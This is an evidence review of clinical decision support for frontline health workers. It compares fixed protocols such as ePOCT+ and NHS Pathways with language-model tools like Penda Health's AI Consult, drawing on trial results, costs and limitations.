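Rich countries have used fixed protocols for decades in telephone triage, where a nurse or call handler works through scripted questions and tells the caller how urgently to seek care and where. Many nurse lines in North America use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, which are lists of questions for each symptom, written by two physicians. In England, the NHS 111 line takes over 50,000 calls a day. Call handlers without medical training answer them using a set of algorithms called NHS Pathways.

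Staff also miss steps when they assess patients by phone. For *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres* (2008), researchers had people pose as patients and phone 17 centres. On average, staff asked only 21% of the questions the agreed standard required, and they underestimated urgency in 41% of calls.

Triage software has long been in use, but it is not clear that it makes triage safer. *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services* (Sexton, Dale and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 31 studies of telephone triage with decision software. Nurses did the triage in 26 of them, and only three covered call handlers without clinical training. Studies of demand mostly found that other services became less busy or saw no change. Evidence on patients' health was scarce. Four studies reported how many callers were later admitted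 to hospital, and their results suggested that some callers may have been given advice that was not urgent enough.

*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) gives the best view of the call-handler model. About half of NHS 111 callers go through triage twice, first with a call handler and then with a clinician, usually a nurse, who uses different software. The researchers linked 98,946 such calls to hospital records for the following 24 hours. Call handlers had told 70,428 callers that they needed care within two hours, but only 21% of them went to an emergency department. Clinicians put 19,984 callers in the same band, and 46% of them went. In an earlier study, the same team found that clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of calls and raised it for about 12%.

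Call handlers following the script sent too many people to urgent care, but they missed fewer who needed it than clinicians did. Emergency departments later classed 3,003 callers as needing immediate or very urgent care. Call handlers had recommended care within an hour for 52.5% of them, and clinicians for 23.2%. Among all callers who went to an emergency department, call handlers had recommended care within six hours for 93.5%, and clinicians for 80.4%.

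Both sets of figures have limitations. The clinician spoke to the caller last, so callers may have gone to the emergency department partly because the clinician advised it, which would make the clinicians' results look better than they should. The data also exclude callers whom NHS 111 sent straight to emergency care or advised to look after themselves. An over-cautious script can still miss urgent cases. Sexton and colleagues cite another study in which 11% of people advised to look after themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and 88% of those had urgent needs.

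A Danish study, *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, found a similar trade-off. A panel of 24 physicians judged recorded calls and found that nurses using decision software underestimated urgency in 3.7% of calls, compared with 7.3% for general practitioners. The nurses overestimated it in 9.1%, significantly more often than the general practitioners.

ePOCT+ is similarly cautious. Tan reports that health workers in the Tanzanian trial followed only 119 of the tool's 582 recommendations to refer a child to hospital. Treatment failure was about as common among the children they didn't refer (4.6%) as among those they did (4.3%). The workers may well have been right to overrule the tool, as IMCI danger signs flag many children who turn out not to be severely ill. But the comparison is weak evidence, because treatment failed in only about five of the referred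 children, and those children were probably sicker to begin with. Some families also refuse referral because they can't afford the journey or the hospital stay, and changing the rules wouldn't fix that.

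## The case for open-ended language models

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, used written rules before it used a language model. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records, to remind clinical officers what to do. Korom and colleagues report that within 12 months adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, helped by other quality programmes that Penda ran at the same time. But the trees covered only a small part of the work and could not handle the variety of cases officers saw in a day. Officers still fell short in taking histories, reaching diagnoses and managing patients.

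That experience is central to the case for open-ended advice. Penda makes the case together with OpenAI, whose model it uses; PATH, a non-profit global health organisation; and academic partners such as the University of Birmingham. They argue that a language model can read the note a clinician already writes, comment on nearly any complaint, and cost only cents per visit. They have a stake in the question. OpenAI funded the first large study of Penda's tool and took part in the analysis, and Penda staff co-wrote both that study and the later trial.

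### What the rules leave out

The best-known rules are too narrow for most of Penda's patients. Of the 9,347 whom Agweyu and colleagues analysed in their trial, only 23% were under five, the age group that IMCI covers. A tool for children up to 15, like some versions of ePOCT+, would still exclude the 62% who were adults. Patients also had a wide range of diagnoses, sometimes several at once: 45% had one involving the ears, nose, throat, teeth or eyes, 20% a urinary or reproductive one, 15% a muscle or joint problem and 13% a neurological or psychiatric one. Rural clinics may well see more children, and a panel could write rules for adults. But each new branch takes clinicians' time to draft, review and test, and many conditions are probably too rare to justify that time.

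OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example of what breadth can add. A clinician had diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis in a patient who was also vomiting. The blood count showed a haemoglobin of 9.9 g/dL and unusually small red cells. The model flagged that the diagnosis left out the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency to the record. A sore-throat protocol would have caught this only if someone had written a rule about red cells. But the patient also tested negative for group A streptococcus, and the model's printed reply contains no challenge to the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis, which stayed in the final record, whereas a written rule about that test would have flagged the problem every time.

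The second complaint about rule-based tools is that they require too much typing. Agweyu and colleagues write that rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with clinic routines have limited these tools' impact in poorer countries. This is plausible, since health workers often skipped measurements in the early ePOCT+ trials, but they support it with a 2024 paper on the limitations of language models. Few studies of decision support report how often clinicians use it, and those that do generally find low uptake, at about 34%. That figure isn't specific to tools for frontline workers. Low uptake affects language models too, since Penda's clinicians left its first one unused in about 40% of visits.

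A model also saves data entry only where clinicians already type their notes. Penda has had electronic records since 2017, but a community health worker with a paper register has no note for the software to process. Even at Penda, some clinicians complained that the tool took up time because it needed fuller notes, and writing them offset part of the data entry it saved.

A language model costs very little to run compared with the salary of a supervising doctor. Agweyu and colleagues put the average cost at US$0.04 per patient, which would come to about $16,000 a year over Penda's 400,000 annual visits. This excludes the record system, the internet connection and the staff who adjust prompts and coach clinicians. A rule engine also costs almost nothing to run once it is built. Compared with rules, a language model saves money mainly when the tool is extended, because it can comment on a new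 condition without anyone writing a new decision tree.

### Whether rule-based support brings only modest gains

Supporters of language models often add that the older, rule-based tools did little good. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, write that rule-based support "delivered modest average gains" and often got in the way of clinicians' work. Their source is a meta-analysis by Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*. Two of the four authors of the 2026 paper work for the Gates Foundation, which funds research on language models for health workers.

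Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 controlled trials, most of them randomised, with 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group 39.4% of patients received that care, so the tools brought it to about 45%. For prescribing alone, the gain was 4.4 points. In the 30 trials that also measured how many patients reached a clinical target, such as a certain blood pressure, or avoided a bad event, the median gain was 0.3 points.

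"Modest" is a fair word for what Kwan and colleagues found, but their review hardly covered frontline health workers. They excluded any study in which fewer than half of the participants were physicians or physicians in training, and any tool that ran outside the clinic's usual record system. Both criteria would exclude a trial of ePOCT+. Most of the tools they included were also much simpler than a protocol that guides a whole visit. The tool used at most one piece of information about the patient in 82 of the 122 trials, and clinicians had to enter clinical findings into it in only nine. SPS's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, a commentary for the NHS, cites an editorial that attributes the weak results to the difficulty of building good tools inside commercial record systems. That is another reason not to extend the results to a stand-alone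 app.

The trials also came mostly from rich settings. Of the 129 that met the criteria, 85 were from the United States. Kwan and colleagues do not break down the other 44 by income, so the number from poor countries is unknown but probably very small. The results also vary too much for the average to be a good forecast. A quarter of the trials found gains of 10 to 62 points. Gains were about 15 points larger in children's care than in other care, although only nine trials covered it, and somewhat larger where few patients were already getting the recommended care. Both conditions are common in frontline clinics. But gains were nearly 4 points smaller outside the United States. In *Effects of computerised clinical decision support systems*, Mebrahtu, Skyrme and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence for nurses and allied health professionals separately because nobody had done so systematically.

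The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence for or against fixed protocols in frontline clinics. The Tanzanian trial of ePOCT+ is far more relevant, and it found a large effect, with antibiotic prescribing about two-thirds lower than under usual care.

Kwan and colleagues' findings are a better guide to Penda's AI Consult, which is an alert inside an electronic record. They predicted that even the most effective AI would run into the same limits, because its output would still have to change what a clinician does. Penda's first study fits the prediction. Korom and colleagues' figures work out at about 7 percentage points fewer visits with treatment errors and 5.5 fewer with diagnostic errors, close to the average for the older tools. OpenAI compares the effect to that of antibiotic stewardship programmes and of alerts that encourage statin prescriptions, and stresses that one system achieves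 it across many kinds of decision. This breadth is a better argument than the one about modest gains. If two tools improve each decision about equally, the one that covers more decisions does more good, provided it does no worse on the common ones that rules already handle.

### Questions from Rwandan community health workers

The best evidence that models can handle frontline questions comes from a study in Rwanda, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 community health workers in four districts used their phones to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. They described the patient, the background, what they thought was wrong and what they had done, then asked a clinician for advice. Local nurses accepted 5,609 of the 7,143 recordings. Malaria was the largest named category,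 with 1,133 questions, followed by maternal and newborn health with 802.

Fourteen general practitioners with two to five years of experience and six senior nurses wrote answers, as if they were staffing an advice line. Five language models answered the same questions. The researchers then drew a random subset of 524 questions, and pairs of senior doctors scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each of 11 measures:

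- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- accuracy of knowledge
- logical reasoning
- irrelevant content
- important omissions
- how severe any harm could be
- how likely harm would be
- clarity
- fit with the local context
- demographic bias

When two doctors differed by more than a point, they met to settle it. They failed to do so for 18 questions, which left 506.

All five models outscored the clinicians. Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 4.48. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, which puts them at roughly 3.7, and its lead on individual measures ranged from 0.38 to 1.10. The models' scores also varied less across topics, which is perhaps the most encouraging result for a tool meant to cover everything. Gemini-2 scored 4.32 on its worst topic, water and sanitation, which was higher than the nurses'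 4.08 on their best, maternal and newborn health.

Style explains part of the gap. The clinicians wrote short answers, and Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that the graders seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured ones. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for omissions. These omissions matter because a busy doctor on a real advice line might leave out the same things, but a community health worker treating a sick child might also prefer the short answer. The study also did not include a fixed protocol. It supports the claim that a model would give better written advice than a junior doctor, but does not show whether it would beat the decision algorithm that Rwandan community health workers already have.

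In Kinyarwanda, one model, Meditron-70B, produced unusable text. The other four scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English, but still higher than the clinicians. PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) cites tests where GPT-4o scored 12 to 20 percentage points lower on medical reasoning in African and South Asian languages than in English. That gap looks much larger, though the two scales aren't comparable. In the Rwandan tests, linguists had also corrected every transcript before it was given to the models, which wouldn't happen in a clinic. PATH warns that speech recognition often misreads the mixture of English and local terms that health workers use, especially in a noisy room.

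An answer cost an average of $5.43 from a general practitioner and $3.80 from a nurse, against $0.0035 from a model in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, which needs more tokens for the same content. Rutunda and colleagues describe the models as over 500 times cheaper, though these averages give ratios of about 860 to 1,550. They think the clinicians' fees were probably inflated, but the gap would still be wide at a tenth of those fees. Checking the models' answers would cost far more than generating them, since each assessment by a senior doctor cost $9.17. Even at a tenth of that price, reviewing one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year.

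Gemini-2 and GPT-4o are now several generations old. Newer models would probably do better, but scores on this test are already near 4.5 out of 5, which leaves little room for improvement. OpenAI reports that scores on HealthBench, its own test of health conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and its later model o3. Agweyu and colleagues cite both the Rwandan study and a Kenyan benchmark by Mwaniki and others (2025) as evidence that models could improve frontline care. The Kenyan benchmark compared models with clinicians on locally written primary care vignettes, or short case descriptions.

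### How AI Consult works

Penda's first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, gave written feedback on request. Clinicians had to click a button during the visit and choose an area such as documentation or patient management. An early internal audit of 100 cases found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Asking for help interrupted the consultation, and clinicians who were confident in a wrong decision had no reason to ask.

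The second version of AI Consult, from January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record and moves on, the software sends the model everything entered so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers. The five parts are the chief complaint with vital signs, the clinical notes, the tests ordered, the diagnosis and the medications. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then leave the plan unchanged without giving a reason. Kwan and colleagues found that gains were 4.8 points larger with tools that made clinicians both acknowledge an alert and write down a reason for overriding it.

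Getting the timing right took several attempts. Penda first tried running the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was embarrassed to change it. In another early design, closing a red alert counted as leaving a field, so it triggered a new review of the unfinished note, which could produce another red alert. Penda added the green tick because clinicians without one sat waiting in case a warning was coming.

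Penda also had to decide which problems the model should flag. At first the model gave red alerts for real gaps in the patient's history that no clinician in a busy clinic would fill, so Penda relaxed the threshold. The model also flagged missing blood pressures in children, which Penda doesn't routinely measure. Advice that arrives after the prescription is of little use, so Penda preferred a fast model to slower ones that reason at length, and rewrote the software until replies took under three seconds on average.

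OpenAI bases its claim that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor" on this work, none of which improved the model's medical knowledge. Korom and colleagues call the remaining problem the "model-implementation gap", the difference between what a model can do and what clinics get from it. They also credit colleagues at each clinic who coached users, and managers who showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. A clinic that installs the same model without any of this work or support should expect less benefit.

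### From written answers to patients

The main objection is that good answers to written questions do not show good care. In the Rwandan study, someone had already examined the patient, noticed what mattered and put it into words. Nurses then discarded 21% of the recordings, some because they contained too little information for a sound answer. A deployed tool would receive those questions too. The models also answered each question only once, without being able to ask for missing details such as the breathing rate, and nobody had to act on the advice. Rutunda and colleagues concede most of this, and Brey and colleagues, though hopeful about language models, agree that benchmark scores rarely reflect clinics with poor connections, few tests and unreliable referral.

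Supporters of open-ended models reply that they now test them on real consultations, not just benchmarks. Penda put its tool into live visits, and the trial described in PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) was designed to measure referrals, prescriptions of antibiotics and malaria drugs, patients' satisfaction, and an expert panel's view of the advice. In Rwanda, researchers began recruiting in July 2025 for a study that gives a model audio recordings of 800 real consultations, so the model doesn't rely on the health worker's summary.

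But moving to a clinic does not fully answer the objection if the researchers still judge the care from written records. Abaluck and colleagues point out that such reviews test whether a record is internally consistent and cannot reveal what the clinician overlooked or chose not to write down. If an officer misses a child's chest indrawing, neither AI Consult nor the physician who later grades the visit will detect the mistake. A tool that prompts for fuller notes may also raise the grades more than it improves the care. Korom and colleagues raise a similar concern about the part of their study in which language models did the grading.

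Patient outcomes avoid that problem, but the case for language models is weaker there. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the later trial improved decisions without significantly changing short-term outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues answer that deaths and hospital admissions are so rare in primary care that detecting a modest difference could take more than 100,000 patients, and that better decisions may still improve health in the long run. The point about numbers is sound, but it applies equally to the rule-based tools in Kwan and colleagues' review, which also improved decisions more clearly than outcomes. It would be unfair to excuse only one kind of tool on those grounds. Better decisions also differ in how much they help patients. Giving oxygen to an infant who is short of it can save a life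 within the hour, whereas a more complete note may change nothing for the patient.

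## Trials of fixed protocols: antibiotics and recovery

Researchers have tested fixed protocols on far more patients than they have tested language models on, and most of the protocol trials recorded both whether a child got an antibiotic and how the child was a week later. ePOCT+ and its predecessors, ALMANACH and e-POCT, cut recorded antibiotic prescribing by more than half in Tanzania and Rwanda, but a similar tool in Cambodia and a tool related to ePOCT+ in Tanzania made no clear difference.

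| Trial | Who got the tool | Consultations | Antibiotics with the tool | Antibiotics in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMANACH, Tanzania, 2010–11 | Two of four clinics | 1,465 | 15.4% | 84.3% |
| e-POCT, Tanzania, 2014–16 | Individual children, at random | 3,169 | 11.5% | 29.7% (with ALMANACH) |
| ePOCT+, Tanzania, 2021–22 | 20 of 40 facilities, at random | 44,306 | 23.2% | 70.1% |
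| ePOCT+, Rwanda, 2021–23 | 16 of 32 health centres, then all; not at random | 59,921 | 24.5% | 70.5% |
| TIMCI, Tanzania and India, 2022–23 | 24 of 172 facilities, at random | 157,677 (39,191 with the protocol) | No significant fall | 74.2% (ages 2–59 months) |
| Cambodia, 2024–25 | 15 of 30 health centres, at random | 4,752 | 56.1% | 60.5% |

The percentages for ePOCT+ cover only new consultations in which the health worker recorded the final treatment in the app, which flatters the tool.

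### Two early trials with hired clinicians

*New Algorithm for Managing Childhood Illness Using Mobile Technology (ALMANACH)* (Shao, Rambaud-Althaus and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in two pairs of neighbouring clinics, one pair in Dar es Salaam and the other in a rural district. One clinic in each pair was randomly assigned to use the algorithm. In those clinics, two study clinicians instructed to follow it strictly saw 842 children. In the other two clinics, the usual staff saw 623 children without extra training or supervision. By day 7, 97.3% of the children in the ALMANACH group had recovered, according to their caretakers, compared with 92.0% under usual care. By day 14, almost every child in both groups was well.

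In the comparison group, the usual staff diagnosed an infection that needed an antibiotic in 38.7% of children but prescribed one to 84.3%, so more than half of their antibiotic prescriptions went to children whose recorded diagnosis didn't call for one.

Only 23 children in the ALMANACH group were still ill at day 7. Seven had pneumonia and had taken antibiotics from the start. Two others had gone home with a diagnosis of a cold and no antibiotic, and had pneumonia a week later. An 11-month-old with a "likely viral infection" developed cellulitis, a spreading skin infection, and spent ten days in hospital. All 23 eventually recovered.

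The trial had only two clinics on each side, so its results cannot separate the effect of the tool from other differences between the clinics. The children also differed at the start, when 82% of those under usual care had a fever, compared with 68% in the ALMANACH group. The trial also tested two supervised clinicians as much as the algorithm. Its results suggest that the rules are reasonably safe when someone follows them, but ordinary staff may not follow them. A later pilot, with nine randomised facilities and 504 children, came closer to ordinary practice. According to the review *Behavioural interventions to address rational use of antibiotics in outpatient settings*, inappropriate prescribing was 70% under usual care, 26% with ALMANACH on paper and 25% with ALMANACH on a phone.

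The 2017 trial of e-POCT was a harder test, because its comparison group used ALMANACH. Keitel and colleagues randomly assigned feverish children under five at nine clinics in Dar es Salaam to one of the two tools. They counted a treatment failure if the child developed severe symptoms, had pneumonia on or after day 3, or was still ill at day 7. e-POCT would pass if its failure rate was no more than 3 percentage points higher than ALMANACH's. Its rate was lower, at 2.3% against 4.1%, a difference of 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.0). There were also fewer deaths and later hospital admissions within 30 days, with about 10 in the e-POCT group and 24 in the ALMANACH group.

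ALMANACH led to antibiotics for 29.7% of children in this trial, compared with 15.4% in its own earlier trial, probably because every child in this one had a fever. Severe disease accounted for 57% of antibiotic prescriptions with e-POCT, whereas 70% of those with ALMANACH were for non-severe respiratory infections. Keitel and colleagues also followed 544 children who received usual care and were not randomised. Of these, 94.9% got an antibiotic and treatment failed in 4.6%.

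This trial is the best evidence that patients can receive fewer antibiotics and recover better. But the team had planned to test only whether e-POCT was no worse than the other tool, not whether it was better, and study clinicians again used both tools. Keitel and colleagues describe the trial as a first safety test and expect e-POCT's value in practice to depend on whether health workers follow it.

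### ePOCT+ with the usual staff

*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* reports a larger trial, in which the facilities' own nurses and clinical officers used the tool. Research assistants phoned or visited families about a week later and counted a treatment failure if the child was neither cured nor improved, or had gone into hospital unexpectedly. Treatment failed in 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ facilities and 3.8% under usual care (adjusted risk ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.10). The upper end of that interval is well below the limit of 1.3 that the team had set, and would mean about four extra failures per 1,000 children.

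Unplanned return visits within the week were less common with ePOCT+ (1.8%) than without it (2.9%), even though more parents left without an antibiotic. After adjustment, however, the confidence interval was too wide to confirm a difference. Families gave their children further medicines about equally often in both groups (7.1% and 7.2%). Antibiotic prescribing fell most for respiratory complaints, by 62 percentage points, and least for infants under two months, by about 26.

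The main weakness is that health workers reported their own prescribing. The researchers also sent the ePOCT+ facilities charts that compared their antibiotic rates, which gave staff a reason to leave a prescription out of the record. About 15% of families didn't complete the follow-up.

The Rwandan trial, in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, had a weaker design. The researchers divided 32 health centres by geography to imitate a government rollout, while trying to balance patient numbers and infrastructure. One group used ePOCT+ throughout. The other gave usual care for five months and then switched to ePOCT+, and its recorded antibiotic prescribing fell from 70.5% to 27.5%. That is close to the first group's 24.5%, so a difference between the two sets of centres can't easily explain the result.

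The results on recovery are less reassuring. Five callers, who didn't know which centres had the tool, phoned families to ask how the child was, but 30% of families are missing from the results. The team had sent community health workers to find some of these families, then discarded their reports because they contained implausibly few failures. Among children whose consultations were completed in the app, treatment failed in 14.0% with ePOCT+ and 12.8% under usual care, a risk ratio of 1.07 (0.97 to 1.18). Among all children with follow-up, the risk ratio was 1.14 (1.02 to 1.26). This second interval is entirely above 1, so failures were significantly more common with ePOCT+, but it is also below the non-inferiority limit of 1.3, so the tool still counted as non-inferior.

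Severe outcomes, mostly hospital admissions that no health worker had advised, affected 43 of 6,520 children with ePOCT+ and 25 of 6,932 without. The Rwandan team suspects that the first group of centres had sicker patients, since severe outcomes did not rise significantly when the second group switched to ePOCT+. That argument is weaker than it seems, because the risk ratio after the switch was 1.64 (confidence interval 0.94 to 2.85), not far below the 1.88 between the groups. Among all children with follow-up, hospital admissions of any kind did rise significantly after the switch. However, very few children died, and most of those who went into hospital without a referral were cured or improving by day 7. The tool also helped workers spot severe illness, which could itself increase admissions. The finding should be tested in a randomised trial, but it doesn't show that withholding antibiotics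 harmed these children.

### Trials with little or no effect

The Cambodian trial is the most sobering of the group because it found no clear reduction in antibiotic prescribing, even though its tool had much in common with ePOCT+. The tool checked for danger signs and called for an oxygen reading and a CRP test, and local physicians helped write it. In *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing*, Wynberg, Mishra and colleagues (2026) randomised 30 health centres and enrolled patients with fever aged one and over, about a third of them 15 or older. Adjusted prescribing was 5 percentage points lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 24 points lower to 15 points higher.

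The interval is so wide because the share of patients prescribed antibiotics ranged from zero at one centre to 95.7% at another. Wynberg and colleagues had planned for a ρ, which measures how alike patients in the same centre are, of 0.025, but found 0.43. Assigning whole centres instead of individual patients multiplies the sample size needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per centre. With about 158 patients per centre, that factor is roughly 5 for the planned ρ and 69 for the one found. By this estimate, the 4,752 patients provided less information than 100 assigned individually would have. The trial therefore can't show that the tool has no effect, but it does make a fall of 46 percentage points, as in Tanzania, very unlikely in these centres.

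In the intervention centres, the tool recommended an antibiotic for 813 of 2,324 patients (35%), but workers prescribed one to 45.6% of the patients for whom it recommended none. Among patients with a CRP below 10 mg/L, which makes a serious bacterial infection less likely, 37.6% still got an antibiotic. Workers also followed only 25 of 376 recommendations to refer a patient to hospital. None of this seemed to affect recovery, since 94.9% of patients with the tool and 93.8% without it were fully well within a week.

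The TIMCI trial was much bigger, with 157,677 children under five in India and Tanzania (Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues, 2025, *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*). Most intervention facilities got only pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, but 24 in Tanzania also got a fixed protocol. According to Mjungu, Bulogeleje and colleagues (2023), in *A journey to digitalize integrated management of childhood illnesses tools*, this protocol was adapted from ePOCT+. Antibiotic prescribing did not fall significantly. Low use can't explain why the result differed from that of the successful Tanzanian trial of ePOCT+, because health workers used the protocol for about 75% of children in both trials.

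Other results fall in between or near zero. *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms* (Langet, Faye and colleagues, 2025) compared care in Kenya and Senegal before and after the TIMCI tools arrived. The Rwandan paper reports a 15% to 23% fall in antibiotic use there. *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI* (Sarrassat, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) evaluated IeDA in Burkina Faso as districts adopted it in stages. It mainly examined whether workers followed IMCI more closely, and Wynberg and colleagues list it among the studies that detected no effect on antibiotics. The Rwandan paper also counts an observational study of a programme in rural Nigeria among those without a significant reduction.

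The large falls in antibiotic prescribing come from trials run by the groups that built the tools, which is reason for some suspicion. But several of the same Swiss and Tanzanian institutes ran TIMCI and published its disappointing result, so selective reporting seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### What observers saw in the consulting room

Health workers typed in most of the trial data themselves. In *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2024) also had clinical officers observe consultations at 18 of the 40 Tanzanian facilities. In 450 consultations with children aged 2 to 59 months, the observers noted which of 14 IMCI symptoms and signs the worker checked. On average, workers with ePOCT+ checked 46.4% of them, compared with 26.3% for workers without it. After adjustment for differences between facilities,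 staff and patients, the gain was 15 percentage points.

| What the worker checked | With ePOCT+ | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Cough or difficult breathing | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| Unable to drink or breastfeed (danger sign) | 47.6% | 20.9% |
| Vomiting everything (danger sign) | 36.0% | 18.2% |
| Convulsions (danger sign) | 33.3% | 7.1% |
| Breathing rate, where relevant | 28.7% | 8.2% |
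| Weight | 56.9% | 16.9% |
| Arm circumference, from 6 months | 64.9% | 2.1% |
| Pallor | 32.0% | 5.8% |

Only the differences in weight, arm circumference and pallor were statistically significant after adjustment. The sample was small, and the facilities varied a lot. The three best facilities with ePOCT+ averaged at least 60%, and the three worst averaged below 30%.

ePOCT+ required an answer for every IMCI symptom and sign except height and arm circumference, and workers used it throughout 95% of the observed consultations. Given these figures, many workers must have entered answers for symptoms and signs they hadn't checked. Some of those answers were probably right. Tan and colleagues give the example of a two-year-old with a runny nose who is smiling and playing in the room, and who almost certainly has no danger signs. The app also accepted an estimated breathing rate. But for a child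 with a cough, such as the 18-month-old at 44 breaths a minute, the IMCI decision on amoxicillin may depend entirely on that rate, and workers counted breaths in only 47 of 164 relevant cases. They measured arm circumference, which was optional in the app, more than twice as often.

This is the most direct evidence against the premise that a tool requiring every step will get health workers to do the steps they skip. It comes from a randomised trial in fairly ordinary conditions, so it deserves more weight than the better results of the older before-and-after study in Tanzania. The observed rates may even be too high, because the observer's presence probably encouraged the staff. Across the whole trial, workers completed only about 76% of consultations with the tool.

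The observers' count of prescriptions supports the main result. They saw antibiotics prescribed in 37.3% of consultations with ePOCT+ and 76.4% without it. In the same facilities on the same days, staff recorded 30.6% and 67.8%. The records were 7 to 9 points too low in both groups, but the gap between the groups was nearly the same in both counts. Prescriptions also matched the diagnosis more often with ePOCT+, in 81.9% of cases compared with 51.4% without it. That comparison assumes the worker's diagnosis was correct, so a wrong diagnosis with the matching treatment counts as appropriate.

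### Consultations that went ahead without the tool

In both ePOCT+ trials, health workers often treated children without completing the consultation in the app, and the researchers then had no record of the prescription. Their main analyses left these children out. As a check, they assumed that every missing child had received an antibiotic:

| Comparison | Completed with the tool | Antibiotics, completed consultations | Antibiotics, all new consultations, worst case |
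|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 76% | 23.2% v 70.1% | About 42% v 73% |
| Rwanda, between groups | 75% | 24.5% v 70.5% | 43.3% v 80.0% |
| Rwanda, before and after the switch | 64% | 27.5% v 70.5% | 53.3% v 80.0% |

The worst case puts the tool at a disadvantage, because more records were missing with it than without it in Tanzania, and more were missing after the switch than before it in Rwanda. If Tanzanian workers who skipped ePOCT+ prescribed at the usual rate of 70%, the overall rate would be 0.76 × 23% + 0.24 × 70%, or about 34%, still about half the usual level. The Rwandan team thinks the true effect is nearer to the worst case than to the headline figure. If use of the tool stays at about three-quarters, a health ministry should probably plan on antibiotics for 35% to 45% of children rather than 23%.

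Much of the reluctance seems to come from paperwork. Workers in some facilities had to enter the same patient in the app, a paper register and a separate electronic record. Staff turnover and heavy patient loads added to the problem in the more remote Rwandan centres. Technical trouble contributed in Tanzania, where research assistants reported IT problems on 7.3% of days in the ePOCT+ facilities and power cuts on 6.1%. Workers who used the tool could overrule it, and in Rwanda about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were their own additions.

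The reduction in antibiotic prescribing lasted throughout both trials. In the Rwandan centres that used ePOCT+ for ten months, recorded prescribing was 24.5% in the first five months and 28.3% in the next five, and workers kept using the tool for 75% of consultations. In Tanzania, prescribing in the ePOCT+ facilities seemed to decline further during the 11-month trial. After the Rwandan trial, the ethics committee approved an amendment for routine use, with a shorter consent process and no follow-up call. Neither trial paper reports use or prescribing after the research ended. This is a serious gap because the trials provided support that a ministry might not maintain. In the Rwandan centres, assistants opened a case on the tablet for each child before the consultation, and the implementation team reviewed prescribing trends with the staff.

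### How much rare harm the trials could miss

An antibiotic rate is easy to measure because most children contribute to it, but death is so rare in primary care that even 44,306 consultations give a poor estimate of its rate. In the Tanzanian ePOCT+ trial, 9 of 14,396 children with the tool died within a week, compared with 11 of 14,363 under usual care. The adjusted risk ratio was 0.66, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.84. With usual-care mortality at about 8 per 10,000, this interval is compatible with anything from roughly six fewer deaths per 10,000 children to six more. The tool would also mean about 4,600 fewer antibiotic prescriptions per 10,000 children, so even a small added risk per child could matter.

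The number of children needed to settle the question follows from the standard formula for comparing two proportions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

A trial would need about 98,000 children in each group to detect a rise in deaths from 8 to 12 per 10,000, even if researchers could assign children individually, and a cluster trial would need more. None of the trials of fixed protocols was nearly that large.

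Non-use also makes harm harder to detect. If a quarter of children in the intervention group never go through the protocol, any harm it does is averaged over the whole group and looks smaller. That is a good reason to analyse completed consultations separately. But workers choose which consultations to complete, and they may skip the tablet when a child is very ill, so this analysis loses some of the protection against bias that randomisation gives.

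TIMCI came closest to testing for rare harm. The team expected 1.1% of children to have severe complications, meaning death or a late or unreferred hospital admission, within a week. Among children aged 2 to 59 months, the rates were 0.14% in the control group (77 of 54,318), 0.25% with oximeters alone (143 of 56,968) and 0.35% with oximeters and the protocol (128 of 36,805). After adjustment, the increase over the control group was about one child per 1,000 in both intervention groups, but it was statistically significant only for oximeters alone.

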